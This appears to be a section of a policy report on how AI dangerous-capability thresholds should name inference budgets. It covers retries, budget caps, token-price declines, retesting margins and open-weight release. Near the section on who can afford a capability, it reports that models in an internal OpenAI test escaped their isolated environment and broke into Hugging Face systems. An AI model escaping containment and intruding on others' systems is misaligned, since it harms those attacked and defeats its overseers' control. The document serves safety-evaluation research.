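The two rules always agree when the tester counts each run's best score so far, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their curves. Optimisation researchers often score in a similar way. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) describes fixed-budget analysis as looking for the best solution an algorithm has seen within its budget, even if the algorithm later moved away from it. The rules can disagree when the tester scores the model's final answer.

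Longer reasoning sometimes makes that answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model reads that "you have an apple and an orange", then some irrelevant mathematics, and then a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, and 85% to 90% right with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. If the threshold were 95% on this test, Claude Opus 4 would not cross it under a large fixed budget but would cross it under a cap of the same size, which allows shorter reasoning.

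Gema and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The models they tested are also more than a year old. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained for shorter and longer runs on tasks closer to agents' real work. On one simple task, an agent trained for shorter runs succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while one trained for runs twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps. On another, the agent trained for longer runs often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while fixing it. Eight attempts are very few, and the paper compares different agents rather than one agent at different budgets, but a large fixed budget could plausibly cause the same kind of failure.

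A cap handles these cases better, because a person who wants to misuse a model can choose to stop it early. But a cap uses the highest of several noisy measurements, which tends to be too high. METR saw this on NanoGPT when it tracked each agent's best result so far. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress, but METR re-tested their final versions and found no improvement over the starting point. A developer that uses a cap should repeat the test at the budget with the highest score and judge the model on the new runs.

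### Agents that know their budget

So far *s*(*x*) has depended only on how much the model spends, but it can also depend on how much the model expects to spend. Someone with a week for a job will start differently from someone with a day. METR therefore recommends telling both people and agents their budget, though it notes that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited how many searches and page visits web-search agents could make. Without any reminder of the limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of a set of hard research questions with a limit of 10 uses per tool and 12.6% with a limit of 100. With the higher limit, it made only about 14 searches on average before stopping. When the researchers added a running count of what the agent had used and had left, it scored 12.8% with the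 limit of 10 and 14.6% with the limit of 100. The differences are a couple of points, about the size of the margins of error, but the count improved the average score for all three models on all three sets of questions.

A tester can measure a cap by running the model separately at each budget and telling the agent its limit each time. A single run at the ceiling, with progress read off at smaller amounts, is cheaper but can mislead. An agent that expects to spend $100,000 might use its first $1,000 on a careful survey, while one that expects only $1,000 might go straight for the most likely weakness. The single run would then understate what the model can do with $1,000. Separate runs needn't cost much more, since one run at each of the five budgets in the invented example would cost at most $111,110, or 11% more than a single run at $100,000.

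### One long run or many short ones

A rule that limits spending to *x* also has to specify whether *x* covers one run or all of them. The invented figures are per run. For an attacker who can recognise success at no cost and divides a total of *x* into *n* equal runs, the earlier formula for independent attempts puts the chance of at least one success at

1 − (1 − *s*(*x*/*n*))^*n*

If an attacker spends $10,000 on one long run of the invented model, it succeeds 35% of the time. If they spend the same amount on a hundred $100 runs, each with a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. Reaching a 50% chance takes 35 of these runs, which cost $3,500 in total, less than a tenth of the $40,000 needed with a single run. A $10,000 cap on one run would therefore put the model below a 50% threshold, while the same cap on total spending would put it above. Very short runs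 are less efficient here, since at $10 a run the attacker would need 693 attempts and almost $7,000 to reach 50%.

These totals are close to a best case for the attacker, because real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. Splitting a budget across several runs also helps only above a certain total. When McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short runs with one long one, the short runs began to do better at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they did better only near the top of the range, at totals of at least 5 million tokens. Each run on those benchmarks needs a substantial budget to make any progress, so splitting a smaller total produces ten runs that all fail.

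Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one run at the full budget, though the benchmark had only twelve problems. A developer can't tell in advance which division will be most dangerous for a new model and task, so the safer rule caps total spending and lets the tester divide it however works best. An attacker can also abandon runs that are going badly and move the money to better ones. METR notes that sharing out a budget this way measures something different from giving every task an equal budget.

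### A fixed limit on unsolved mathematics

A benchmark from September 2026 shows how results under a fixed limit differ from results without one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends at $300 of spending or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

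Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra would have stayed below a threshold of 5% of the conjectures under the fixed limit but crossed it, at 7%, when all attempts were counted.

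The totals make the effect of longer runs look larger than it was. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the cost of every success, and the most expensive was $1,384. Each of the three additional conjectures was solved at least once for between $363 and $617. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures. Two of the additional conjectures were solved in only one attempt out of three, so luck played a part and some of the gain came from trying again. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", but they keep the extra results out of Astra's score and call for a systematic study.

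One conjecture, number 74, has enough successes to draw a rough capability curve from real data. Astra disproved it in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. Two of the six attempts would have finished under a limit of $100, four under $200, and all six under $300. With *t* at 50%, *C*(*t*) is $150. The setups varied between attempts, and the calculation assumes that Astra would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

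Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The page counts solutions from any source, so the total doesn't show what Astra could have done with more money.

Even the result under the fixed limit required a judgement about spending. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software priced tokens at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and removed one solution, to conjecture 1, because it had cost $405. Otherwise the score would have been 3 of 68. They couldn't correct for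 the effect on Astra's planning. When it had spent $300 at the true prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, so it was pacing itself for a budget of well over $500.

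## Tokens, dollars or hours, and what falling prices do

Epoch AI meant to limit each attempt on the Erdős problems to $300, but a pricing error let attempts run to about $550. A token limit would have avoided the error but left open how much each attempt could cost. The choice between tokens, dollars and hours matters even more when prices change.

### What each unit measures

Tokens are the easiest unit to enforce. The scaffold counts them during the run, and the count doesn't depend on what the provider charges, so another tester can repeat the run under the same limit. But a large model uses more computing per token than a small one, and prices vary too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, found prices for input text from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, so 50 million input tokens could cost anywhere from 50 cents to $7,500.

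Token count doesn't determine cost, even for a single model, because providers charge much less for cached tokens, which are text the model has already processed and rereads from a stored copy. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put the discount at around tenfold in *The Price of Progress* and found that cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. An agent on a long task constantly rereads its own work, so two runs with the same token count can have quite different bills.

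Dollars put models of every size on one scale, but a model has no single price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model that had three prices at release: a discounted launch rate, the standard rate that a price aggregator recorded, and the rates of resellers. Large customers also negotiate discounts and rarely disclose them. Someone who runs a public model on their own chips pays for hardware and electricity instead.

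Elapsed time is a poor limit on what an attacker can do, because agents can work in parallel. Suppose each $100 run of the invented model takes an hour. A hundred runs then take a hundred hours in sequence or one hour in parallel, with the same total cost and the same chance of success. Elapsed time matters when the work can't be divided and the attack has to finish before a defender notices. A developer worried about such an attack could add a time limit to a dollar limit.

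The hours in a time horizon, by contrast, measure how long a human would need for the same task. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, objects that forecasts based on these hours leave out what the work costs. He estimates that over seven years of exponential growth in the horizon, models became 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

Tokens are the better unit for comparing models, because a price cut can't then be mistaken for an improvement in ability. Dollars are the natural unit for describing what a threat actor can afford. A developer can use both by setting the threshold in dollars and recording each test in tokens, with the price and the date. Anyone can then convert an old result to dollars at the new price.

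### How fast prices fall

Estimates of the annual fall range from a few percent to several hundredfold, largely because they measure different things.

The slowest estimated price decline comes from tracking individual models. Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found just one case in their data of a closed model's token price changing. Developers mostly lower the price of a given ability by releasing a new model, not by discounting the old one.

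Zhu therefore also estimated the price of a constant level of capability, using the regression

log *p* = *α* + *βθ* + *δₜ*

Here *p* is a model's price per token, *θ* is a capability score that Zhu fitted to many benchmarks, and *δₜ* is the effect of month *t*. The change in *δₜ* is the price change that capability doesn't explain. Prices fell by an estimated 40% a year on this measure, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate depends heavily on the gaps between models' capability scores. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed, but under some methods the estimated rate of decline fell by more than half.

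Other researchers measure the cost of reaching a fixed score with the cheapest suitable model. In 2025, Epoch AI looked at the price per token and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Gundlach and colleagues also counted the tokens used and found that the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They give three reasons for the lower figure: newer models use more tokens per question, their data begin in April 2024 and so miss the earliest price cuts, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI did.

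In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the estimate accounts for the number of tokens used as well as their price, and covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored about 81% on a science test at a cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

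Zhu's rate is much slower partly because it averages over all the models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest. That can't explain the whole difference, because even among the cheapest models above a high capability cutoff, Zhu found that prices fell only a little over twofold a year. The studies also cover different periods, and Zhu's index shows no fall from January to July 2026.

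The price per completed task would be the most useful figure for a threshold, but Zhu's estimates are all compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a result that the November revision withdraws. The estimates also don't refute Emberson and Roodman's figure, since they cover only 14 of the 87 models used to calculate it.

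How new a dangerous ability is may matter more than the average rate at which prices fall. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman found the cost of achieving a given score falls about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and 5-fold. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. An ability that has just crossed a threshold is new, so its price may fall unusually fast at first.

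Prices may also fall more slowly than these estimates suggest. Developers may train models for well-known benchmarks, which would make a given score get cheaper faster than useful work does. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark in these studies closest to a long cyber task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a nearly fivefold fall on it, but their 90% interval includes no fall at all.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of achieving the best available score grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. A dangerous ability may therefore appear first at a high budget and become cheap later. A developer that tests only at a low budget would find it late.

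### Cheaper tokens and fewer tokens

The cost of a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token, and the two can move in opposite directions. On the coding tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each token cost about twice as much. If both ratios held, Astra would cost about two-thirds as much per task. It would then be about three times as efficient as Sol under a token budget but only about 1.5 times as efficient under a dollar budget.

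Token use doesn't always fall from one model to the next. AISI reports that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens but do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall in cost into the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms. They treated the extra fall among closed models as the effect of competition, since anyone can offer an open model and its price should already be close to cost. Their figures for the science questions imply a factor of about 1.2 a year from competition, 1.4 from hardware and 3.2 from algorithms. For competition mathematics, the factors are about 2.5, 1.4 and 3.3. Competition therefore explains most of the difference between the 5-fold annual fall on the science questions and the 12-fold fall on the mathematics. The algorithmic factor includes reductions in both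 the number of tokens a model needs and the computing needed per token, but a fixed token budget would register only the reduction in tokens.

### The invented model as prices fall

The invented model needs about $40,000 to reach the 50% threshold. Suppose the model stays the same but its price per token falls tenfold a year. The cost after *y* years is 40,000 × 10^(−*y*), which reaches $1,000 when

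*y* = log₁₀(40,000 / 1,000) = log₁₀ 40 ≈ 1.6

Suppose also that the model costs $10 per million tokens on the day of the test, so $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. The developer could write its budget as either number, but the two are equivalent only on that day.

| Years after the test | Success with $1,000 (invented) | Success with 100 million tokens (invented) | Cost of 100 million tokens (invented) |
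|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | $1,000 |
| 1 | 35% | 10% | $100 |
| 1.6 | 50% | 10% | $25 |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | $10 |

Under the $1,000 budget, the model crosses the threshold after about 1.6 years without any change to the model, because the 4 billion tokens it needs for a 50% success rate cost $1,000 by then. Under the token budget it never crosses, although the danger is the same. A developer could raise the token limit every year as prices fall, but that would amount to using a dollar budget.

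Falling prices affect a budget cap in the same way as a fixed budget in the same unit. They don't affect a plateau rule, because the curve flattens at the same number of tokens whatever the price. Parity with human cost gets easier to reach each year unless wages fall as quickly as token prices. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that current models cost roughly 3% of what a human would on tasks where they succeed half the time. If that held for dangerous tasks, a model would usually meet the parity condition as soon as it could do the task.

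A closed model's list price hardly moves, so it is unrealistic to assume that the same model will fall to a tenth of its price each year. At Zhu's 7% a year, $40,000 would take more than 50 years to fall to $1,000. An ability usually gets cheaper because a newer model offers it for less, and that model should have its own test before release. But cutting an old model's price also increases what an attacker can do with $1,000, so under a dollar threshold a price cut would require a safety check. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks.

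### Retesting and safety margins

The obvious response to falling prices is to retest on a schedule. If reaching the threshold costs *C* today, the budget is *B* and prices fall by a factor of *f* each year, the model crosses after

*T* = log(*C*/*B*) / log *f*

years. The next review should come before then. At a tenfold annual fall, the invented model has 1.6 years under a $1,000 budget but only about six weeks under a $30,000 budget. The same interval for every model would therefore be wasteful for some and too long for others.

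Repeating the whole test on the invented model would cost $2 million, at $100,000 for each of twenty runs. But if only the price has changed, the developer doesn't need new runs. It can apply the new price to the old curve in tokens and read off the success rate at almost no cost. New runs are necessary when someone has found a better scaffold or prompting method, or when the old test's budget was too small to produce results that can be repriced.

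Prices also fall too unevenly for a fixed review schedule to track them well. In Zhu's index, two months out of 18 account for half of the total decline, and both coincide with the arrival of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. A review after each price cut or major improvement in scaffolds would respond sooner than an annual one, and a fixed date would ensure that a review happens even if neither occurs.

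Alternatively, the developer can add a safety margin for expected price falls by testing at *B* × *f*^*T* instead of *B* to cover the next *T* years. The table applies this to the invented model's $1,000 budget, assuming each published estimate holds for the dangerous task. Success rates come from the same straight-line interpolation as before.

| Assumed annual price fall | Test budget and success, six-month margin | Test budget and success, two-year margin |
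|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | $1,300, 13% | $2,800, 21% |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | $2,200, 19% | $25,000, 45% |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | $3,200, 23% | $100,000, 60% |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, 2026) | $3,600, 24% | $169,000, at least 60% if success doesn't fall |
| 40-fold (Epoch AI, 2025, science questions) | $6,300, 30% | $1.6 million, at least 60% if success doesn't fall |

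With a two-year margin, whether the model crosses the 50% threshold depends on which estimate the developer uses. It stays below if prices fall fivefold a year and crosses if they fall tenfold, and Gundlach and colleagues' results are compatible with both rates. With a six-month margin, the model stays below the threshold under every estimate in the table. It would stay below even at the 75-fold annual rate for a newly reached ability, which requires a test at about $8,700, where the model succeeds 33% of the time.

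A long margin also brings in safeguards early. If prices fall tenfold a year, the two-year margin would require the developer to slow or block legitimate work about 1.6 years before anyone could reach the threshold for $1,000. For a closed model, a short margin with frequent repricing is better, because the developer can still tighten safeguards or withdraw the model when the estimated cost changes. This has limited value if a competitor's model offers the same ability for less, because attackers can switch to it.

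### Models that nobody can recall

Retesting is much less useful for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a later test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer can't add safeguards to the copies that other people hold. The developer therefore has to allow for every later fall in price when deciding whether to release the model, so the margin has to be longer.

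The margin that testers can afford also depends on how fast prices fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If nothing else changed, the invented model's $40,000 would take about nine years to fall to $1,000, and a five-year margin would require a test at about $7,300, where the model succeeds 32% of the time. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same margin would require a single run costing $100 million. Chip prices alone understate the rate, because outsiders can also compress the model, train it further and write better scaffolds. The tenfold rate is probably too fast, because it includes the gains from replacing the model with newer ones.

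A developer could object that a long margin exaggerates the effect of its own release. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so another open model may soon offer the same ability more cheaply. That limits how long one release makes a difference, but it doesn't justify ignoring later price falls, because every developer could use the next developer's release as an excuse. A developer could instead offer the model through its own service for six months or a year before publishing the weights, and reprice the test as tools improve. Researchers and businesses that need the weights would have to wait, but the developer could still decide not to publish them.

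## The case for naming a budget, and the objections

Prices, margins and retests matter only if a threshold should name an inference budget at all. The five main arguments for naming one rest on different premises. Some justify a budget only for ranking models, which is easier than showing that a model is safe to release.

### Retries can lift a weak system

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in 2022, wrote programs for coding competitions. It solved close to 0% of problems on a first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the system's ten best answers was right. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites these results as a sign that accuracy can keep rising with inference compute, with no apparent limit.

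A model doesn't improve between its first try and its millionth, so a threshold with no limit on retries can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one whose user keeps retrying.

Gains from retries can easily be mistaken for gains from a better scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code or reflected on their mistakes before trying again. A much simpler method did about as well as the best of them. It called GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed some example tests. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this method, and the third cost over 50 times more. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same mistake is possible with any model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that makes five calls and outranks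 a single call, when the whole improvement may come from the four extra samples.

Kapoor and colleagues call retrying "scientifically meaningless", which makes sense if the aim is to find better agent designs. A safety team could fairly reply that it doesn't care whether success comes from a better design or from retrying, because a system has been breached even if the hacker needed a thousand attempts.

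There is good reason to let testers retry, but they should count what the retries cost. AlphaCode's success rate doubled when the number of attempts rose from 1,000 to a million. If the danger threshold were a 30% success rate, only someone who could pay for a million attempts would reach it with AlphaCode. Unless the threshold includes a budget, it is unclear whether that person's results should count.

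Retries also help only if someone can recognise a success. METR quotes a study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking one answer from many stop improving after several hundred samples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the label "oracle-assisted" for any test that retries only because the evaluator knows the last answer was wrong, which a real user would need resources to find out. The argument from meaning is therefore strongest for hacking and coding, and weaker where results are hard to check.

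### Comparable and repeatable results

Stating an inference budget removes one source of inconsistency in capability testing. Two scores are hard to compare if one model had ten times the budget of the other, and a score is hard to reproduce if the first tester didn't record the budget. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently, which makes comparisons difficult unless they standardise carefully.

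A budget is repeatable only if it comes with a description of the scaffold. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 experiment with different agent setups, in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33. Suppose the invented model's developer uses a scaffold that costs 33 times as much to run as the best one. The $1,000 budget then buys what about $30 would buy with the best scaffold, and the success rate falls from 10% to about 1%. The budget also needs a rule for what counts as spending. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would count failed calls, abandoned branches of work and any timeout that incurs a charge.

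A more serious objection is that models can rank differently at different budgets. A second invented model with success rates of 5% at $100 and 20% at $100,000 would beat the first one at the lower budget but score far below it at the higher one. It is unclear how often this happens. MIRI reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, which suggests that reversals between large and small models are uncommon. But since newer models gain more from extra spending, the gap between two models can change a lot even when their order doesn't.

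*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing generations of models under the same protocol and over the same wide range of budgets. This keeps the benefit of stating a budget without relying on a single one. If success levels off early, one budget is enough, as METR says of scores at a fixed expenditure.

### Testing takes money and time

A developer can keep a promise to run a test only if it can afford to. A single run is often cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, recently spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. But testing one leading model on GAIA, a single benchmark, can cost $2,829 before any discount for cached text.

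As AISI points out, testing is expensive because it requires many tasks and several repeats of each. If the invented model succeeded in 7 of 20 runs at $10,000 each, the measured rate would be 35%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 59%. That interval includes the 50% threshold, so the developer would have spent $200,000 without establishing whether the model's true success rate is below it. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 350 runs and cost $3.5 million.

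METR (2024) designed an example testing protocol for a small team with a few million dollars, a sum it considered small next to the cost of training a leading model. The speaker in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Developers of leading models can afford this, but many outside testers can't.

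Time may limit testing more than money does. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who had five days and could run only one attempt at a time would finish two runs of that length, even with a larger budget in dollars.

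Some testing costs have nothing to do with inference. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cyber benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

One objection is that limiting a tester's budget doesn't limit an attacker's. This is correct, so the cost of testing is a reason to limit the budget for the test but not the budget named in the threshold. A developer can set its threshold at $100,000, test at $10,000 and estimate what the model could do with the full amount. If it instead sets the threshold at $10,000 because that is all it can afford to test, it is letting its testing budget determine what counts as dangerous.

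Naming a budget could still help outside testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give these testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." If a developer promised in its safety framework to allow a test at a stated budget, testers would know how much access to ask for, and outsiders could see whether they got it.

### How many people can afford the capability

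According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could enable a particular actor to accomplish. More people can afford $1,000 than $100,000, so a capability that costs $1,000 to use is available to more people who might misuse it. A threshold that ignores cost treats a $1,000 capability and a $100,000 capability as equally dangerous.

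Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people would each pay for one $1,000 run of the model and one person would pay for a $100,000 run. The expected number of successes is 100 × 10% = 10 in the first group and 1 × 60% = 0.6 in the second. Most of the expected successes come at the lower budget, where the model's success rate is well below the 50% threshold. A developer that takes accessibility seriously should therefore set a lower threshold for smaller budgets. If it uses several cost ceilings, each needs its own threshold.

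Counting successes this way weights them all equally. For the worst harms, even one success may be too many, and a rich state that needs only one can pay for it. The argument from accessibility therefore can't justify ignoring expensive capabilities, though it can justify stricter rules for cheap ones.

How much a criminal could afford to spend also matters much less when the danger comes from the model itself. CSIS includes cases in which a model does something harmful on its own, and it cites OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was running those models, so outsiders' money played no part. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training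 or internal tests. For this kind of threat, the relevant budget is the most that the developer spends on its own runs.

### Setting the number before the results

A developer faces the most pressure to release a model when the model is finished and competitors are close behind. If the threshold doesn't name an inference budget, the developer can see the results first and then decide how much spending was realistic, which a budget fixed in advance prevents.

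Developers have often kept some discretion over their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that listed capabilities which might need stronger safeguards but left their thresholds for a later version. Anthropic said the right threshold and safeguards weren't yet clear, which was probably true. But without thresholds, nobody could check in advance what result would require a response.

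However, discretion can also lead to more caution. Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes this decision and a "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic has since acknowledged, in which tests don't clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones. OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Under a rigid rule, a developer could have cited a score of 45% at the stated budget as grounds for taking no extra precautions.

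A developer can commit to applying the safeguards automatically if the model reaches the success rate at the stated budget, and still be free to apply them on other evidence if it falls short. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers decide beforehand that a certain improvement in performance, or a certain amount of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems from the threshold.

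### Who picks the number

Any budget figure is arbitrary, since a model doesn't become dangerous when spending on inference passes $1,000. The 50% success rate and the training-compute thresholds already in use are arbitrary too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) accepts that training compute is an imprecise indicator of harm and recommends using such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. An inference budget can serve the same purpose. A developer might run a $100,000 test on any model that reaches 5% at $1,000. The invented model, at 10%, would qualify. The filter would miss a model whose success rate stays near zero until the budget is very large, so it shouldn't be the only reason for a larger test. If the threshold doesn't name a budget, the tester has to choose one, which is no less arbitrary.

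A developer could also choose a low number on purpose, which is more worrying. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar case from 2024, when Mistral promoted a new model with a chart that used active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token) instead of price. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B on the chart, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral chose the measure because it made its models look better. A developer choosing an inference budget has an even stronger incentive to pick a favorable number, because a lower budget can save it the cost of safeguards.

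A formula for choosing the budget would limit this freedom, but a reasonable formula can still give a poor answer. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI expects this cost to fall at first as the budget per run grows, then rise as longer runs waste money on hopeless attempts. AISI suggests that testing near the lowest point gives the best estimate of capability without overspending. The figures for the invented model are as follows.

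| Inference budget per run | Success rate (invented) | Cost per success (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| $100 | 2% | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 35% | about $28,600 |
| $100,000 | 60% | about $166,700 |

The expected cost per success is lowest at $100 a run. A developer that followed the formula would test at that budget, measure a 2% success rate and conclude that the model was far below a 50% threshold. The $5,000 figure helps estimate what an attack would cost someone who can keep retrying, but $100 is a bad budget for a test of success on a single run.

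The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort in a test to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it sets by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget grows. Both methods leave room for judgement, so a developer could still choose a budget that suits it. The best protection is to publish the model's success rate at every budget tested. If the invented model's developer chose $1,000 but also published the 60% success rate at $100,000, readers could see how much the choice of budget affected the result.

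A fixed budget also becomes less suitable over time, because low budgets understate the capabilities of the newest models most. A developer can raise the budget for new tests and also keep testing at the old one to track trends. AISI already tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for its hardest tasks.

Finally, a precise figure can make people too confident. People can easily repeat "not crossed at $1,000" as "not dangerous", especially once the caveats are lost. The Frontier Model Forum suggests reporting error margins and treating results as valid only for a limited time, since outsiders often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. Both would help, but the developer should also state the largest budget it tested and whether the success rate was still rising at that budget.

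### Testing the strongest version

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should test the most dangerous version of a model they can build. For example, a developer could train a version of its model to be as good as possible at designing biological weapons, and then test that version. Otherwise it will underestimate the worst case. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and its public reports didn't clearly show that it had followed through.

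A commenter replied that the strongest version of a model doesn't exist yet when the developer releases it, partly because other people keep building better scaffolds. The post's author largely agreed but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Testing them is a reasonable minimum, since a developer can hardly claim that it is impractical to test a model it already has.

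This view is a strong objection to testing an ordinary version of a model at a low budget, but it doesn't remove the need to name a budget. A specialised model still has to stop at some point, and its success rate may still be rising when it does. Special training and inference spending can also substitute for each other. If extra training made the invented model ten times as efficient, its success rate at $1,000 would rise from 10% to 35%. A developer should therefore test the strongest version that the relevant threat actor could obtain, and state the inference budget for the test.

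For a closed model, the relevant version might be the ordinary one with its refusals bypassed. For an open-weight model, the relevant versions include any that outsiders could train themselves, and the cost of that training should count towards the budget.

### One point or a ceiling

A fixed budget is easier to test than a cap on total spending. The developer runs the model at one budget, and an auditor can repeat the test with the same budget and scaffold. But a fixed budget is a poor match for how people use models. Someone with $10,000 can spend less than that on each run, make several attempts, or change the scaffold halfway through. A cap on total spending allows for all of this, but the tester then has to search for the best way to use the money.

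The way evaluators spend a fixed budget can change whether a model crosses the threshold. With $10,000, the hypothetical model falls short of the 50% threshold in one long run but can pass it when evaluators split the money across a hundred short runs.

The best way to split a budget into runs varies between models. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that using ten shorter runs raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse. A tester who gave Opus 4.6 the split that worked best for most models would have underestimated it. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound, so a fuller search could find more capability.

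Under a cap, an auditor can check a developer's report that its model crossed the threshold by repeating the successful setup, but no finite number of tests can prove that no way of spending $10,000 reaches 50%. The cap also gives developers a reason to search carelessly, since a careless search will produce a lower score.

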